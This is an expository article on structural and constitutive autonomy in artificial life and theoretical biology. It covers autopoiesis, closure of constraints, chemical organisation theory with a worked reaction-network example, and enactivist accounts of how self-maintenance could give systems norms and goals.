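# Structural and Constitutive Autonomy: Machines That Rebuild Their Goals and Maintain Themselves

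## Behavioural, constitutive and structural autonomy

Engineers call a machine autonomous when it works without a person at the controls. Some theoretical biologists use the word for something more basic in living things, which build and repair the same bodies that do the building. Researchers in artificial intelligence and artificial life (the attempt to understand life by building lifelike systems) have taken the ideas of structural and constitutive autonomy from that biological tradition. A machine is structurally autonomous when it rebuilds its own motivations, goals and behaviours through changes in its internal structure. It is constitutively autonomous when its own activity produces and maintains what makes it the system it is. Both ideas go back to the Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela, who in the early 1970s described living things as machines that produce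 themselves.

In *Self-Programming* (2009), Nivel and Thórisson, two computer scientists at Reykjavik University, imagined a rover surveying rocks on Mars when an alien appears and waves its tentacles in front of the cameras. They wrote that the rovers of the day would ignore the alien. People on Earth would probably spot it in the images, and engineers would then have to upload new software to change the rover's mission and plans.

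Throughout this, the rover might perform very well, steering round boulders and keeping its instruments working without a driver. This is behavioural autonomy, which means stable or flexible interaction with an environment, regardless of who or what set up the system and its goals. For structural autonomy, the rover would itself have to deal with the alien. Its software would have to look for facts in general, beyond those listed in its mission, and then generate a new mission and the skills to carry it out, within the limits of its hardware, energy and time.

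To have constitutive autonomy, the Curiosity rover would have to keep replacing its wheels, circuits and casing as they wear, through processes that those same parts carry out. *Modelling Early Transitions Toward Autonomous Protocells* (2016), a study of how simple cell-like compartments might have led to living cells, classes the rover as autonomous only in the behavioural sense. Most of the complex molecules in a cell last a very short time compared with the organism, so the cell has to keep remaking them, and some of what it takes in becomes part of the cell. A robot starts out fully assembled, and its fuel powers its movement but doesn't repair its structure.

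### Machines that produce themselves

In *Autopoiesis and Cognition* (1980), Maturana and Varela argued that all living things share a kind of organisation, rather than a vital force. They named it autopoiesis, or self-production. An autopoietic machine is a network of processes that produce, transform and destroy components. Through their interactions, these components continually regenerate the network that produced them. They also make the network a distinct unit by fixing its boundary in the space where they exist. In a living cell, chemical reactions produce both the enzymes that drive the reactions and the membrane that holds the cell together.

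An autopoietic machine exists only while it runs, because the relations between its processes vanish if those processes stop. A car, by contrast, is still a car when parked. Dried seeds and frozen microbes are harder to classify because they stop and later start again, and *Modelling Early Transitions Toward Autonomous Protocells* puts them in a grey area between the living and the inert.

Many machines hold some quantity steady, as a heating system does with the temperature of a room. Autopoietic machines also hold something steady, namely their own organisation. Maturana and Varela contrast them with a car. A running car is also a chain of processes, but those processes don't make the car's parts, which come from a factory. They call such machines allopoietic, meaning that they produce something other than themselves. A crystal isn't autopoietic either, because a fixed arrangement in space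 defines it and it has no processes of production.

They draw a strict sense of autonomy from the contrast with the car. An autopoietic machine subordinates all its changes to maintaining its own organisation, while the changes in an allopoietic machine serve whatever it produces. An observer also has to set the boundary of an allopoietic machine by choosing what counts as its inputs and outputs. On their account, an autopoietic machine has no inputs or outputs. Outside events perturb it, and it changes internally to compensate. By this standard, a rover is no more autonomous than a car, however well it drives itself.

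Here, a system's organisation is the set of relations that must persist for it to remain what it is. Its structure is its actual parts and the actual relations between them, which may change. Fitting a new tyre changes a car's structure but not its organisation, which crushing the car would destroy. A cell constantly replaces its molecules but remains the same cell, because the new molecules stand in the same relations as the old ones.

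So a system can change deeply and still be the same system. Many different materials could also realise the same organisation, since an organisation specifies only the relations between components. Maturana and Varela add, however, that the components must exist in some definite space and have whatever properties the relations need. Researchers disagree about whether code in a computer's memory could meet these conditions.

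The definition deliberately leaves out purpose. Maturana and Varela hold that people give machines their aims, and that an aim belongs to an observer's description of a machine, never to its organisation. Structural autonomy therefore takes its vocabulary from a theory that, in its first form, contained no goals for a machine to rebuild.

### Operational closure

Operational closure is a more general form of the circularity in autopoiesis. A network of processes is operationally closed when each process depends on and enables others in the network. In metabolism, the usual example, the products of one set of reactions go back into the system as the basis for the next. *Pregnant Agencies*, an article on the relation between mother and foetus, describes metabolism as thermodynamically open but operationally closed.

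A system can be closed in this sense while constantly exchanging matter and energy with its surroundings. Living things need this exchange to maintain closure, since a cell that took nothing in would soon die. *A Matter of Time* (2026), which sets out a general theory of agency, therefore locates autonomy in the relations by which a system maintains itself while material flows through it.

Closure also does not require a membrane. In his 1979 book *Principles of Biological Autonomy*, Varela kept the circular dependence between processes but dropped the implication that they must physically make and destroy their components. According to *Plural Embodiment(s) of Mind*, a history of this line of research, he wanted to describe the organisation that all autonomous systems share, at whatever level one studies them. *Towards new concepts for a biological neuroscience of consciousness* lists the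 immune system, the nervous system and insect colonies among the examples of such systems. A colony has a social and territorial boundary but no wall around it.

Closure, though, is easy to achieve if the term is read loosely. A solar-powered rover that drives to sunny ground can charge its battery, and the charged battery lets it drive, so each process enables the other. Yet neither process makes a panel, a motor or a battery. *A Matter of Time* also requires the system to maintain the constraints on which its own continuation depends. These constraints are the structures, such as membranes and enzymes, that channel its flows of matter and energy.

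A candle flame is a harder case, because it does help to sustain itself. Moreno, Etxeberria and Umerez (2008), in *The autonomy of biological individuals and artificial models*, observe that a flame can recover from a small puff of air, as its temperature and the upward flow of air return to their previous state. They still deny it autonomy because, in their view, a flame only reacts and cannot act selectively. Not everyone uses this criterion. *Closure of Self-Determining System Based on Causal and Constitutive Relations* (2026) lists seven variants of closure from the literature, and the formal accounts differ over what has to close.

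### Behaviour and self-constitution

By the mid-2000s, artificial life researchers were using "autonomy" for so many things that they could not say whether their field was making progress. Froese, Virgo and Izquierdo (2007), in *Autonomy*, asked whether the systems of their day were more autonomous than those shown at the first European conference on artificial life, more than ten years before. To answer this, they sorted the literature into two classes.

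Some authors defined autonomy by what an agent does. For some of them, a robot was autonomous if it carried its own power supply and computers and needed no tether. Others required an agent to satisfy goals, a test so broad that Stan Franklin, the author of *Artificial Minds*, counted a thermostat, whose only task was deciding what to do next. In one sense, even a remotely controlled Mars explorer qualified. Others wanted behaviour that was robust and flexible. None of these authors required the agent to have made itself, so it could qualify even if a designer had imposed its identity from outside.

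The other class came out of work on autopoiesis and concerned how a system constitutes itself. No existing robot was autonomous by this standard, because a robot's persistence as a unit is independent of its operation. Froese, Virgo and Izquierdo used the term "behavioural autonomy" for what interested the robot builders and "constitutive autonomy" for what interested the successors of Maturana and Varela.

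Froese and colleagues hoped that distinguishing behavioural from constitutive autonomy would stop two camps talking past each other. Robot builders tended to play down the difference between robots and animals, while writers in the autopoietic tradition treated it as absolute. Under the distinction, both can be right about the same machine, because it may behave almost as flexibly as an animal without producing itself as an animal does. Froese and colleagues thought it safe to say that artificial agents had become more autonomous in their behaviour, but the vast majority of the research did not address how an agent's identity, or the limits within which it must stay to survive, could arise from its own operation.

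Separating behavioural from constitutive autonomy left problems with both notions. Behavioural autonomy covers so much, arguably even thermostats, that the word risks becoming meaningless. Constitutive autonomy is defined more precisely, but it applies to little besides organisms and so excludes most of the research that might explain it.

Behavioural autonomy plainly comes in degrees, though nobody had settled how to measure them. Views differ on whether constitutive autonomy does too. Varela held that a system either is autopoietic or is not. Mark Bickhard, whom Froese and colleagues cite for the opposing view, counts a system as autonomous in so far as it actively contributes to its own persistence, and that contribution can be larger or smaller. Vernon, Lowe and colleagues (2015), in *Embodied cognition and circular causality*, accommodate both positions. They plot systems on a plane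 with one axis for each kind of autonomy, reserve a band at the bottom for systems with no constitutive autonomy, and let the systems above it differ in how much they contribute to their own maintenance. A rover would fall within the band, perhaps with high behavioural autonomy.

In organisms the two kinds are hard to separate. Moreno and colleagues give the example of a cell that pumps ions across its membrane. Pumping is an interaction with the surroundings, and it depends on a chain of internal reactions. Without the pumping, the cell would suffer an osmotic crisis and those reactions would stop. A model of behaviour that assumes a living body leaves out this dependence. That may be a reasonable simplification for studying how an animal finds food, but the model cannot explain how the animal stays alive.

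### Structural autonomy

Nivel and Thórisson introduced the term "structural autonomy" two years after that review, defining it partly by contrast with behavioural autonomy. A behaviourally autonomous system selects and tunes goals and behaviours that programmers wrote in advance, for situations they also described in advance. A structurally autonomous machine constructs and reconstructs its motivations, goals and behaviours as a result of changes in its internal structure. Nivel and Thórisson adapted the definition of an autopoietic machine by replacing its components with programs, as the first step in a longer proposal about programs that write other programs. They departed from biology on survival, arguing that "death is no threat to a computer" but that failing to define and fulfil its mission should be. Their machine therefore needs a purpose other than staying alive, which people must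 initially supply. In the prototype they had built, the process of change did not change the drives, which are the top-level goals that a designer gives a system.

Structural autonomy concerns how a system's goals change, while constitutive autonomy concerns what keeps the system in existence. Structural autonomy is more loosely related to behavioural autonomy. A machine that can rewrite its goals should cope better with unforeseen situations, so the difference should eventually show in its behaviour. But someone who watched the rover drive towards the alien on a single occasion could not tell whether it had generated a new mission or was following a rule about moving objects that an engineer had written years before. They would have to examine the rover's internal workings to find out where the goal came from.

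A system might have constitutive autonomy without structural autonomy. *Autopoiesis* (Varela, Maturana and Uribe, 1974) describes a computer simulation of a minimal case that satisfies the conditions for autopoietic organisation. A chemical system of that kind would keep producing its own components and boundary, and it would need no goals to revise. (Whether the simulation itself produces anything, or only depicts a system that would, is a separate dispute.) The reverse case is the rover whose software writes it a mission to follow the alien. The rover has rebuilt its goals, but it is still made of factory parts that wear out, and writing a new mission cannot replace them.

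The separation is less clear within software. If a system's components are programs, and those programs keep producing the programs that make up the system, then something in the computer's memory is arguably maintaining itself. One could call this a sort of constitutive autonomy, or say that only the hardware persists. The choice depends on what a system must produce to count as producing itself, and authors who use the term "constitutive autonomy" disagree about that.

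### Rival uses of "constitutive autonomy"

*Modelling Early Transitions Toward Autonomous Protocells* uses "constitutive autonomy" in the most demanding sense, which is material: a system builds and maintains its own body. The paper reserves the term for biological systems. Froese and colleagues found it unsatisfactory to restrict autonomy to living systems, because people also want to call some artificial and social systems autonomous. They followed Varela in requiring that a system constitute an identity, which metabolism is one way to do. Vernon and colleagues emphasise the internal processes that keep an agent viable, and add that these must work under precarious conditions, where the agent would cease to exist if the processes failed.

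Other accounts of constitutive autonomy move further from self-production. Farnsworth's *How Organisms Gained Causal Independence and How It Might Be Quantified* discusses it as a matter of causal boundaries, since internal control has no real meaning unless causes inside a system are distinct from causes outside it. Georgeon and Riegler's *CASH only* (2019) defines it as an entity's capacity to perpetually develop its own constitution and its coupling with its environment, and argues that computational entities can acquire it. This definition describes open-ended development and mentions neither decay nor repair. In that respect, it is closer to what Nivel and Thórisson call structural autonomy than to a cell replacing its proteins.

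*OpenLife* (2026), which concerns agents built on large language models, takes the related notion of "life-like autonomy" from the same tradition. An agent has this autonomy if it acts so as to contribute to its own continued existence. This is a weaker requirement than self-production, since an agent that earned the money to pay for its computing would meet it without having made any of the computers.

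Because of these differences, the claim that a machine has constitutive autonomy may be true in one sense and false in another, even when everyone agrees on the facts about the machine. A rover that kept acquiring new routines during its mission might meet Georgeon and Riegler's criterion, but it would not meet the material standard, however many routines it acquired.

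## How a network of processes keeps producing itself

Operational closure requires the processes in a network to depend on and enable one another, but it doesn't specify which parts the system must make itself. A cell, for example, makes its own enzymes but imports its sugar. A useful test has to include the cell despite its imported sugar and still exclude a rover that has never made any of its parts.

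The theoretical biologist Robert Rosen based such a test on a distinction from Aristotle. The material cause of a product is the material that becomes it, and the efficient cause is whatever brings about the change. When an enzyme splits a sugar molecule, the sugar is the material cause of the fragments and the enzyme is their efficient cause. In his 1991 book *Life Itself*, Rosen argued that closure to efficient causation is what separates organisms from all other material systems. A system closed in this way produces all the efficient causes at work within it, though its materials can come from outside.

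Whatever makes a cell's enzymes must also be made, but cells avoid an endless regress because their parts make or maintain one another in a circle. The biochemist Hofmeyr sorts the efficient causes in a cell into three classes. Enzymes drive the chemical reactions of metabolism, which supplies new protein chains. The fluid inside the cell makes these chains fold and assemble into working enzymes and transporters. The transporters sit in the membrane and maintain the fluid, in particular its balance of salts.

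### Closure of constraints

In *Biological organisation as closure of constraints*, Montévil and Mossio (2015) adopt Rosen's idea but consider it too abstract for biologists to apply, because it doesn't help them identify the efficient causes in a real organism. They look for constraints instead. A constraint must affect a process that leaves the constraint's relevant features unchanged. Blood vessels, for example, carry oxygen close to every cell when it would otherwise only diffuse, and carrying it does not alter their shape. An enzyme changes while it is bound to a molecule but returns to its original state after releasing it.

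Both conditions must hold over the same period. Over longer periods, vessels change and enzymes break down, so something has to repair or replace them, which makes one constraint depend on another. An enzyme depends on ribosomes, the cell's protein builders, because they constrain the process that produces it and remain intact throughout.

Montévil and Mossio treat the heart's architecture as a constraint. It channels energy into movement and is much the same after a beat as before it. The heart seems to give energy to the blood, which a constraint cannot do, but they answer that the energy comes from chemicals that the heart's muscle cells use up.

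A set of constraints is closed if each member depends directly on another member, each helps to produce another, and the set does not divide into two separately closed sets. Organisms can rely on each other without depending on each other directly. In a group where some people hunt and others cook, everyone depends on both jobs, but hunting helps only through later steps such as cooking. Montévil and Mossio suggest that such a group is therefore not a single closed system. Partners in a symbiosis may depend on each other directly, which makes it harder to say where one system ends.

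Closure applies only to constraints, so a closed system can still take in matter and energy. These flow through the processes, while the constraints steer the flow and stay unchanged. The system can also rely on some constraints it does not produce, as a tree relies on the ground.

The water cycle, by contrast, is circular but not closed in this sense. Clouds turn into rain, rain into rivers, and rivers into seas that feed the clouds again. Each is material for the next, but none constrains the making of another. The solar-powered rover also lacks closure, because it does not produce its own panels. In *Genealogies of organizational closure*, Rubin, Roli and colleagues (2026) warn against confusing closure with feedback loops or recursive algorithms, and argue that no algorithm could fully characterise closure. A thermostat contains a feedback loop, but the loop does not produce the thermostat's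 sensor.

### A test for networks of reactions

Biologists rarely have a complete list of the constraints in an organism, so they can check closure only within the description they have. Chemical organisation theory needs less information, just a list of components and the reactions between them. *Chemical organization theory* (Dittrich and Speroni di Fenizio, 2018) applies two conditions to any set of components.

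The set is closed if reactions among its members yield nothing outside the set. This differs from Rosen's closure, which excludes makers from outside but allows new products. The set is self-maintaining if its reactions could run at rates that replace every component at least as fast as they use it up. (Dittrich and Speroni di Fenizio call this "mass-maintaining", but "self-maintaining" is the more common name.)

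The test for self-maintenance uses a matrix S with a row for each component in the set and a column for each reaction those components can undergo. Each entry is the net number of that component that the reaction adds. The reaction rates form a vector v, and the set is self-maintaining if Sv ≥ 0 for some v whose entries are all positive. Because every rate must be positive, a modeller can't make a failing network pass by setting its decay rates to zero.

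A set that meets both conditions is a chemical organisation. The term refers to a set of components, whereas Maturana and Varela use "organisation" for the relations between components.

An invented network contains gates (m), food (f) and catalysts (c). A gate lets in food without being used up (m → m + f). A catalyst can use food to copy itself (f + c → 2c) or to build a gate (f + c → c + m). Catalysts and gates decay. The table gives the network's matrix and one choice of rates.

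| | Letting in food | Copying a catalyst | Building a gate | Decay of catalysts | Decay of gates | Total change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rate (v) | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | |
| Gates (m) | 0 | 0 | +1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Food (f) | +1 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Catalysts (c) | 0 | +1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 |

Each component's total is the sum of the entries in its row, each multiplied by the rate above it. For food, this is (1 × 2) − (1 × 1) − (1 × 1) = 0. At these rates, the network replaces every component exactly as fast as it loses it. Its reactions also produce only gates, food and catalysts, so the three together are a chemical organisation.

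If someone keeps removing the gates, the food has no source. Copying and building both use food up, so no positive reaction rates can keep its net production at zero or above. The catalysts run short of food and decay, leaving at most some unused food. If someone removes the gates only once, the catalysts may restart the network by building new gates from the remaining food.

Of the eight possible sets of components, only three are chemical organisations: all three components together, food alone (which stays unchanged) and the empty set. *Chemical Organization Theory as a General Modeling Framework for Self-Sustaining Systems* (Heylighen, Beigi and Veloz, 2024) describes chemical organisations as attractors, the states a network tends to settle into.

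The calculation with rates is necessary because circular production alone doesn't guarantee that a network maintains itself. Dittrich and Speroni di Fenizio give the example of two molecules, a and b, that turn into each other while both decay. Each molecule produces the other, so the pair would meet a loose definition of closure. But turning an a into a b doesn't increase the total number of molecules, so nothing replaces those lost to decay, and eventually both kinds disappear.

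### What a list of reactions leaves out

A set can pass this test and still die out, because the condition requires only that suitable rates exist, not that the real network runs at them. Suppose each gate lets in two units of food before it decays, and half of the food goes into building gates. Each gate is then replaced by one new gate, and the network holds steady. If gates start to decay twice as fast, each lets in only one unit of food and is replaced by half a gate on average, so the network dies out. The matrix has not changed, so the three components are still a chemical organisation.

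Montévil and Mossio include time in their definition of closure, concluding that a closed system must have at least one constraint that acts more slowly than the system produces it and at least one that acts faster than the system produces it. The enzyme alkaline phosphatase is an example of the slower kind, because cells make it more quickly than it affects the hardening of bone. *A Matter of Time* makes the stronger claim that closure can't be understood apart from time, since constraints act, decay and regenerate at different speeds.

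The matrix also does not record where the components are. Some are called gates, but nothing in the reactions places them in a wall. The same components would pass the test if they were spread through a pond, and the test cannot distinguish one cell from a hundred identical cells. Autopoiesis also requires the components to produce the system's boundary. Closure of constraints gives a different kind of boundary, in which the constraints in the closed set belong to the system and all others belong to its environment.

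The list of reactions also omits the surroundings. As written, a gate creates food out of nothing, so the reaction must stand for food entering from an outside supply. *Modelling Early Transitions Toward Autonomous Protocells* includes checks on whether abstract reactions of this sort could conserve atoms and whether each could release free energy. The reaction that lets in food fails the check on atoms unless the model includes the outside supply.

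Chemical organisation theory and closure of constraints can also give different results for the same network. In the example, gates and catalysts both act as constraints, and gates depend directly on the catalysts that build them. However, only other catalysts produce catalysts directly. Gates contribute indirectly, by letting in food for a later step. On a strict reading of Montévil and Mossio's definition, the gates and catalysts therefore do not form a closed set, even though the network replaces everything it loses.

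### Candle flames and resilience

Whether a candle flame counts as a chemical organisation depends on how the modeller describes it. The flame's heat turns wax into vapour, and the burning vapour gives off more heat, some of which escapes. Heat and vapour form an organisation if the modeller treats wax as a steady supply from outside and ignores the waste gases. A set that includes wax as a component is not an organisation, because the flame uses up wax and never makes any.

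Heylighen, Beigi and Busseniers (2022), in *The role of self-maintaining resilient reaction networks in the origin and evolution*, accept that flames are self-maintaining, as are convection cells, the circular currents that form in a liquid heated from below. They think living things are much more resilient, meaning able to resist a wide range of perturbations. Reserves of components and more than one way to produce the same component help make a network resilient, and a flame has little of either. CLEA's *The Origins of Goal-Directedness*, a summary of work by a research centre in Brussels, notes that a small drop in the temperature difference may destroy a convection cell.

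The CLEA researchers study resilience by adding or removing components in computer-generated chemical organisations and observing whether the networks survive, collapse or turn into something else. They have not established how wide a range of perturbations a network must survive to count as resilient. Without that threshold, a flame and a bacterium differ in resilience only by degree, even if the difference is large.

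Closure of constraints suggests another reason to exclude the flame, since its wick comes from a candle maker. But the flame maintains the upward current of air that feeds it, which is arguably a constraint it produces for itself. Montévil and Mossio leave open whether some non-living systems have closure. García-Valdecasas (2021), in *On the naturalisation of teleology*, regards such cases as a problem for the whole approach. He argues that non-living processes such as autocatalysis, in which a product speeds up its own production, meet the defining conditions of these theories, which are meant to explain why organisms have purposes.

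### The "organizer"

Márquez-Zacarías, Ortiz-Muñoz and Bingham (2025), in *The Nature of Organization in Living Systems*, define an autonomous system as one that contains what they call an "organizer". They describe a system as a collection of entities and transformations, then select part of it and record the net effects of its transformations in a matrix A, here with a row for each transformation and a column for each entity. The selected part is an organizer if it meets two conditions:

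- **Conservation:** one can give every entity in the part a positive size, listed in a vector n, so that each transformation puts out as much as it takes in. In symbols, An = 0.
- **Cyclicity:** one can run every transformation in the part some positive number of times, listed in a vector u, and end with the same amount of each entity as at the start. In symbols, Aᵀu = 0.

This is a very weak requirement. Márquez-Zacarías and colleagues prove that the smallest organizers are the loops in a system's diagram that do not break down into shorter loops. The molecules a and b turn into each other, so they contain an organizer, even though decay eventually eliminates both. In the invented network, a gate that remains after letting in food is an organizer by itself. The water cycle also contains one. If an organizer is enough for autonomy, almost any cyclic process is autonomous.

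Their model of an organism is much more demanding. The organism must be able to increase the numbers of all its entities and to reduce them through its own processes, with the two in balance. They emphasise this consumption because cells break down worn-out parts in a controlled way that lets them reuse the materials. The invented network has no such process, and its gates and catalysts only decay.

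An organism must also be resilient, which Márquez-Zacarías and colleagues define through "seeds", the smallest stocks from which a system could regrow. In the invented network, one gate and one catalyst form a seed, and so do one catalyst and one unit of food. A system is resilient if consuming its own parts can never leave it without a seed. This definition is more precise than one that refers to a "wide range" of perturbations, but it covers only what is possible. The model orders events but does not give them durations, so a seed might decay before the system could regrow from it.

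### Generating new constraints

A network that passed all these tests might do nothing except keep itself going. *Goal Directedness, Chemical Organizations, and Cybernetic Mechanisms*, by Busseniers, Veloz and Heylighen, used chemical organisation theory to model how goal-directed systems could arise from networks of reactions. Busseniers (2026) later argued that models of goal-directedness have concentrated on how systems maintain themselves, although researchers were first fascinated by how some systems also transform themselves.

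Busseniers defines autonomy as a system's capacity to generate constraints that shape how it generates further constraints. On this view, an autonomous system coordinates many goals and processes as they evolve, rather than upholding one main goal, and a system that organises itself around a fixed goal is only a static version of an autonomous one.

Suppose that the catalysts in the invented network become able to build a pump that brings in a second kind of food, from which they can make further new parts. The pump is a new constraint, and it changes which constraints the network can generate next. The original three components are no longer a closed set, because their reactions produce something outside it. Dittrich and Speroni di Fenizio can represent this as a movement from one chemical organisation towards another, but the original set still fails their test. Busseniers, however, looks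 for exactly this kind of novelty in an autonomous system.

This proposal brings the theory closer to structural autonomy, in which a machine rebuilds its goals. It also weakens the connection between autonomy and survival, because generating new constraints could make the network collapse. This could happen if building pumps took too much of the food that the catalysts need for gates.

### Programs that restart each other

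Chemical organisation theory applies well beyond chemistry. Dittrich and Speroni di Fenizio include among their examples AlChemy, an artificial chemistry in which small programs act on one another to produce new programs. Ordinary computer processes can also meet the theory's conditions. For example, two running programs could each start a new copy of the other whenever it crashes. The pair is closed because the restarts produce nothing except these two programs, and self-maintaining because the restarts replace what crashes remove.

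The two programs are not closed to efficient causation, because a processor carries out every restart and neither program makes processors. It is harder to tell whether they have closure of constraints. Each running program affects whether the other restarts, and is itself unchanged by that restart. Since a closed system may rely on some outside constraints, one could treat the processor as part of the environment, like the ground beneath the tree. But Montévil and Mossio mean constraints that steer flows of matter and energy, and in a computer the circuits steer those flows.

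Montévil and Mossio also observe that the parts of a computer do not disintegrate when someone takes the machine apart, whereas the parts of an organism depend on the whole for their existence. That is true of the circuits, but the two running programs are more precarious, since either would eventually crash for good without the other. The pair can recover from one crash at a time, but not if both programs crash together, because neither is left to restart the other.

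## How self-maintenance could give a system its own goals

The two programs that restart each other keep themselves running, but nothing so far suggests that running is good for them. Maturana and Varela originally thought the same of living cells, because they held that aims belong to an observer's description. Varela later changed his mind, and in a 2002 article he and Andreas Weber argued that organisms have a purpose of their own, which comes from producing themselves. Their argument became central to enactivism, a school of cognitive science that explains minds through the activity of living bodies in their surroundings.

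If the argument works, it connects constitutive autonomy with structural autonomy. A machine that maintained itself would have at least one goal that nobody gave it, and it might develop others from that one.

### From precariousness to norms

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A precarious system must act in order to persist.
2. Some outcomes help it to persist and others threaten it, so outcomes can be better or worse for the system.
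3. The system's own organisation determines which outcomes are better and which are worse.
4. The system therefore has norms (standards by which things can go well or badly for it) that no observer assigned.

A process is precarious if it would run down once the network sustaining it stopped. Froese and Ziemke (2009), in *Enactive artificial intelligence*, take this idea from the philosopher Hans Jonas, who compared organisms with feedback mechanisms such as the one that steers a torpedo to its target. The torpedo still exists when its mechanism is at rest. Froese and Ziemke call this "being by being" and contrast it with an organism's "being by doing".

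Some machines seem to fall in between. Nave (2022), in *Every body's gotta eat*, discusses the control centre that keeps Britain's electricity grid at 400 kilovolts by balancing supply and demand. The centre itself runs on electricity, so if it failed to prevent a long blackout, it would stop working once its backup generators ran out. Its activity therefore depends on its own success, but its wires and transistors would survive the blackout, and it could carry on as before once the power came back. A cell deprived of energy, by contrast, loses the enzymes and membrane it would need to start again. Nave therefore takes the first premise to require a system whose existence, and not just its activity, depends on what it does.

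Nave also denies that stability is enough to give a system goals. The British cybernetician W. Ross Ashby thought of survival as a return to a stable state after a disturbance, which meant that an organism differed from a pendulum only in complexity. If stability were enough, pendulums would have goals too.

The second and third premises are easier to see in a bacterium. *E. coli* cannot live in a strong solution of ethanol. An observer can discover this but doesn't decide it. Genetic engineering can produce *E. coli* that survive on ethanol, and the norm doesn't hold for them. Lactose is good only for a bacterium that has the genes to use it and lives where lactose is available. Norms of this kind can change when a system's structure changes, but at any given time they are facts about that system.

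### Adaptivity

The second premise refers to better and worse outcomes, but self-production alone distinguishes only between a system that produces itself and one that does not. By that standard, every event the system survives is equally acceptable, and an event that destroys it leaves no system for the event to be bad for. Di Paolo (2005) proposed a correction in *Autopoiesis, Adaptivity, Teleology, Agency*. An autopoietic system can tolerate some range of perturbations and internal changes, and he called the states in which it survives its viability set. A large viability set makes a system robust but doesn't enable it to respond to approaching danger.

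For that, the system needs adaptivity, the ability to detect that it is heading towards breakdown and change course before it gets there. On Di Paolo's definition, an adaptive system that is close enough to the edge of its viability set can distinguish tendencies that lead towards it from those that lead away. The system then acts to turn the dangerous tendencies into safe ones, or at least to make them safer.

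Suppose a system has an energy store that loses one unit per step and must stay above zero. By the standard of bare self-production, a system with nine units is no different from one with three or one, because each is alive. With three units and no food, the system will die on the third step unless it detects that its store is falling and finds food in time. Detecting the level is not enough, since a system with three units that is already feeding may be recovering. With nine units and no food, the store falls just as fast, but the system does not need to detect this yet because it has time to correct the fall later.

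How soon a system must react depends on how far away the food is. If it sets out with three units and food is two steps away, it arrives with one left. To arrive with one left when food is eight steps away, it must set out with nine. A level that lets it wait in one place may therefore require it to leave at once in another. Di Paolo's definition does not specify this threshold.

Froese and Ziemke add that the system can monitor the effort its own regulation requires, so it doesn't need an independent view of its surroundings. If the store sprang a leak and lost two units per step, the system would have to work harder to keep the level steady, and that extra effort would indicate how serious the problem was. Adaptivity therefore provides graded norms rather than the single uniform norm that self-production provides.

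Di Paolo and Thompson (2012) describe adaptivity and related ideas as extensions of the original theory of autopoiesis, and perhaps departures from it. Self-production does not entail graded norms, and a very simple self-producing system might lack them. Adaptivity doesn't supply the basic norm either. A rover that drives into sunlight when its battery runs low also detects and corrects a falling charge, but its engineers decided that it should avoid a flat battery.

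### Sense-making and agency

Enactivists use "sense-making" to mean the way a system evaluates what it encounters in relation to its own continued existence. Sugar, for example, is food for a bacterium only because the bacterium's metabolism can use it. Froese and Ziemke argue that sense-making requires both constitutive autonomy and adaptivity, but they do not claim these are sufficient for a full account of agency.

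Paul Bourgine and John Stewart argued that a system can be cognitive without being autopoietic, or self-producing. They imagined a robot that moves around on a table and must neither stand still nor fall off the edge. They counted it as cognitive as long as it used its sensations to guide its actions within these limits. Froese and Ziemke replied by adding an arbitrary rule that the robot must also stay on one half of the table. The robot would then stop being cognitive whenever it crossed the middle, although crossing would matter only to the experimenter.

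The reply is less convincing in the case of the table's edge, since a fall could smash the robot. But the robot would last just as well switched off in the middle of the table. Like a rock, it can be destroyed, but its survival does not depend on its activity as a cell's does.

In *Defining Agency* (2009), Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde set three conditions for being an agent. The system must be distinct from its environment (individuality). It must act in that environment by itself, rather than only be affected by it (asymmetry of interaction). And it must act according to a goal or norm (normativity).

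A bacterium that swims towards sugar meets all three conditions. If a current carries it to the same sugar, the bacterium benefits just as much, but it has not acted. Di Paolo similarly distinguishes being coupled to an environment, as everything is, from regulating that coupling, and he counts only the regulation as behaviour. The rover arguably meets the asymmetry condition, because it controls its own motors. On an enactivist reading, it fails the other two, because engineers determined both what belongs to the rover and what counts as success.

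### Two design principles

Froese and Ziemke turned these ideas into two design principles for what they call enactive AI. The first is that a system must be able to generate its own identity at some level of description. The second is that it must actively regulate its interaction with its surroundings in relation to a viability constraint, a limit it has to stay within.

Researchers can pursue the second principle without the first by imposing the constraint themselves, as in the example of the energy store. This lets them study how adaptivity works, although the norm is still theirs. The first principle is much harder to follow, and Froese and Ziemke call it the "hard problem" of enactive AI. An engineer who designs a machine part by part has already fixed its identity. Artificial evolution has the same problem, because a programmer has to specify the individuals that the algorithm selects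 from. Researchers would instead have to design conditions under which an agent forms itself, and then hope it behaves as they want.

Froese and Ziemke expect such a system to be unusually robust. An ordinary regulator keeps a few variables within bounds but does nothing to protect itself, so a heating system cannot control a room's temperature once its thermostat breaks. A system that maintained its whole organisation would also maintain its regulating mechanism.

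The phrase "at some level of description" is in tension with the claim that no observer assigns the system's norms. Froese and Ziemke included it because a system may look autonomous under one description and not under another. An observer who chooses the right description might just be discovering an organisation that was already there. But if any description is acceptable, observers can find autonomy almost wherever they like, and the norms would again depend on the observer.

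### Goals as second-order constraints

Staying in existence is a very general goal, and most behaviour has more specific ones. In *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, Barandiaran and Rama explain how the specific goals might be connected to the general one. An animal acts through sensorimotor schemes, which are practised combinations of perception and movement such as walking or grasping. These schemes constrain its movements. A goal is a second-order constraint because it shapes how the schemes unfold and combine until the animal reaches the goal or gives it up.

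Barandiaran and Rama treat goals as transient attractors, which form, guide behaviour for a while and then dissolve. An attractor is a state towards which a system tends from many starting points. They reject the simpler definition of a goal as an attractor because an agent could then never fail, since whatever state it ended up in would have been its goal, and the main goal of every living thing would be to die. People also stop pursuing a goal once they have achieved it, whereas an ordinary attractor continues to attract.

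Barandiaran and Rama compare this to a ball rolling across an elastic blanket. The ball follows the slopes, but its weight also changes them as it moves. Agency belongs to the whole system, not the ball, and lies in how that system shapes the blanket, holding a hollow in place long enough for the ball to reach it despite obstacles. The comparison is only a metaphor, since they do not attempt an exact mathematical account.

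Goals are also nested. Someone at a party who wants ginger ale in a particular glass needs both the drink and the glass, but could get the drink from the fridge, a shop or a café. If one source fails, they can try another, but if all of them fail, the goal of having ginger ale fails too, and they may look for another way to enjoy the party. The most general goal is to maintain the person's whole organisation of sensorimotor schemes. Barandiaran and Rama present these goals as a hierarchy for simplicity, though they think real goals overlap and compete more than a hierarchy allows.

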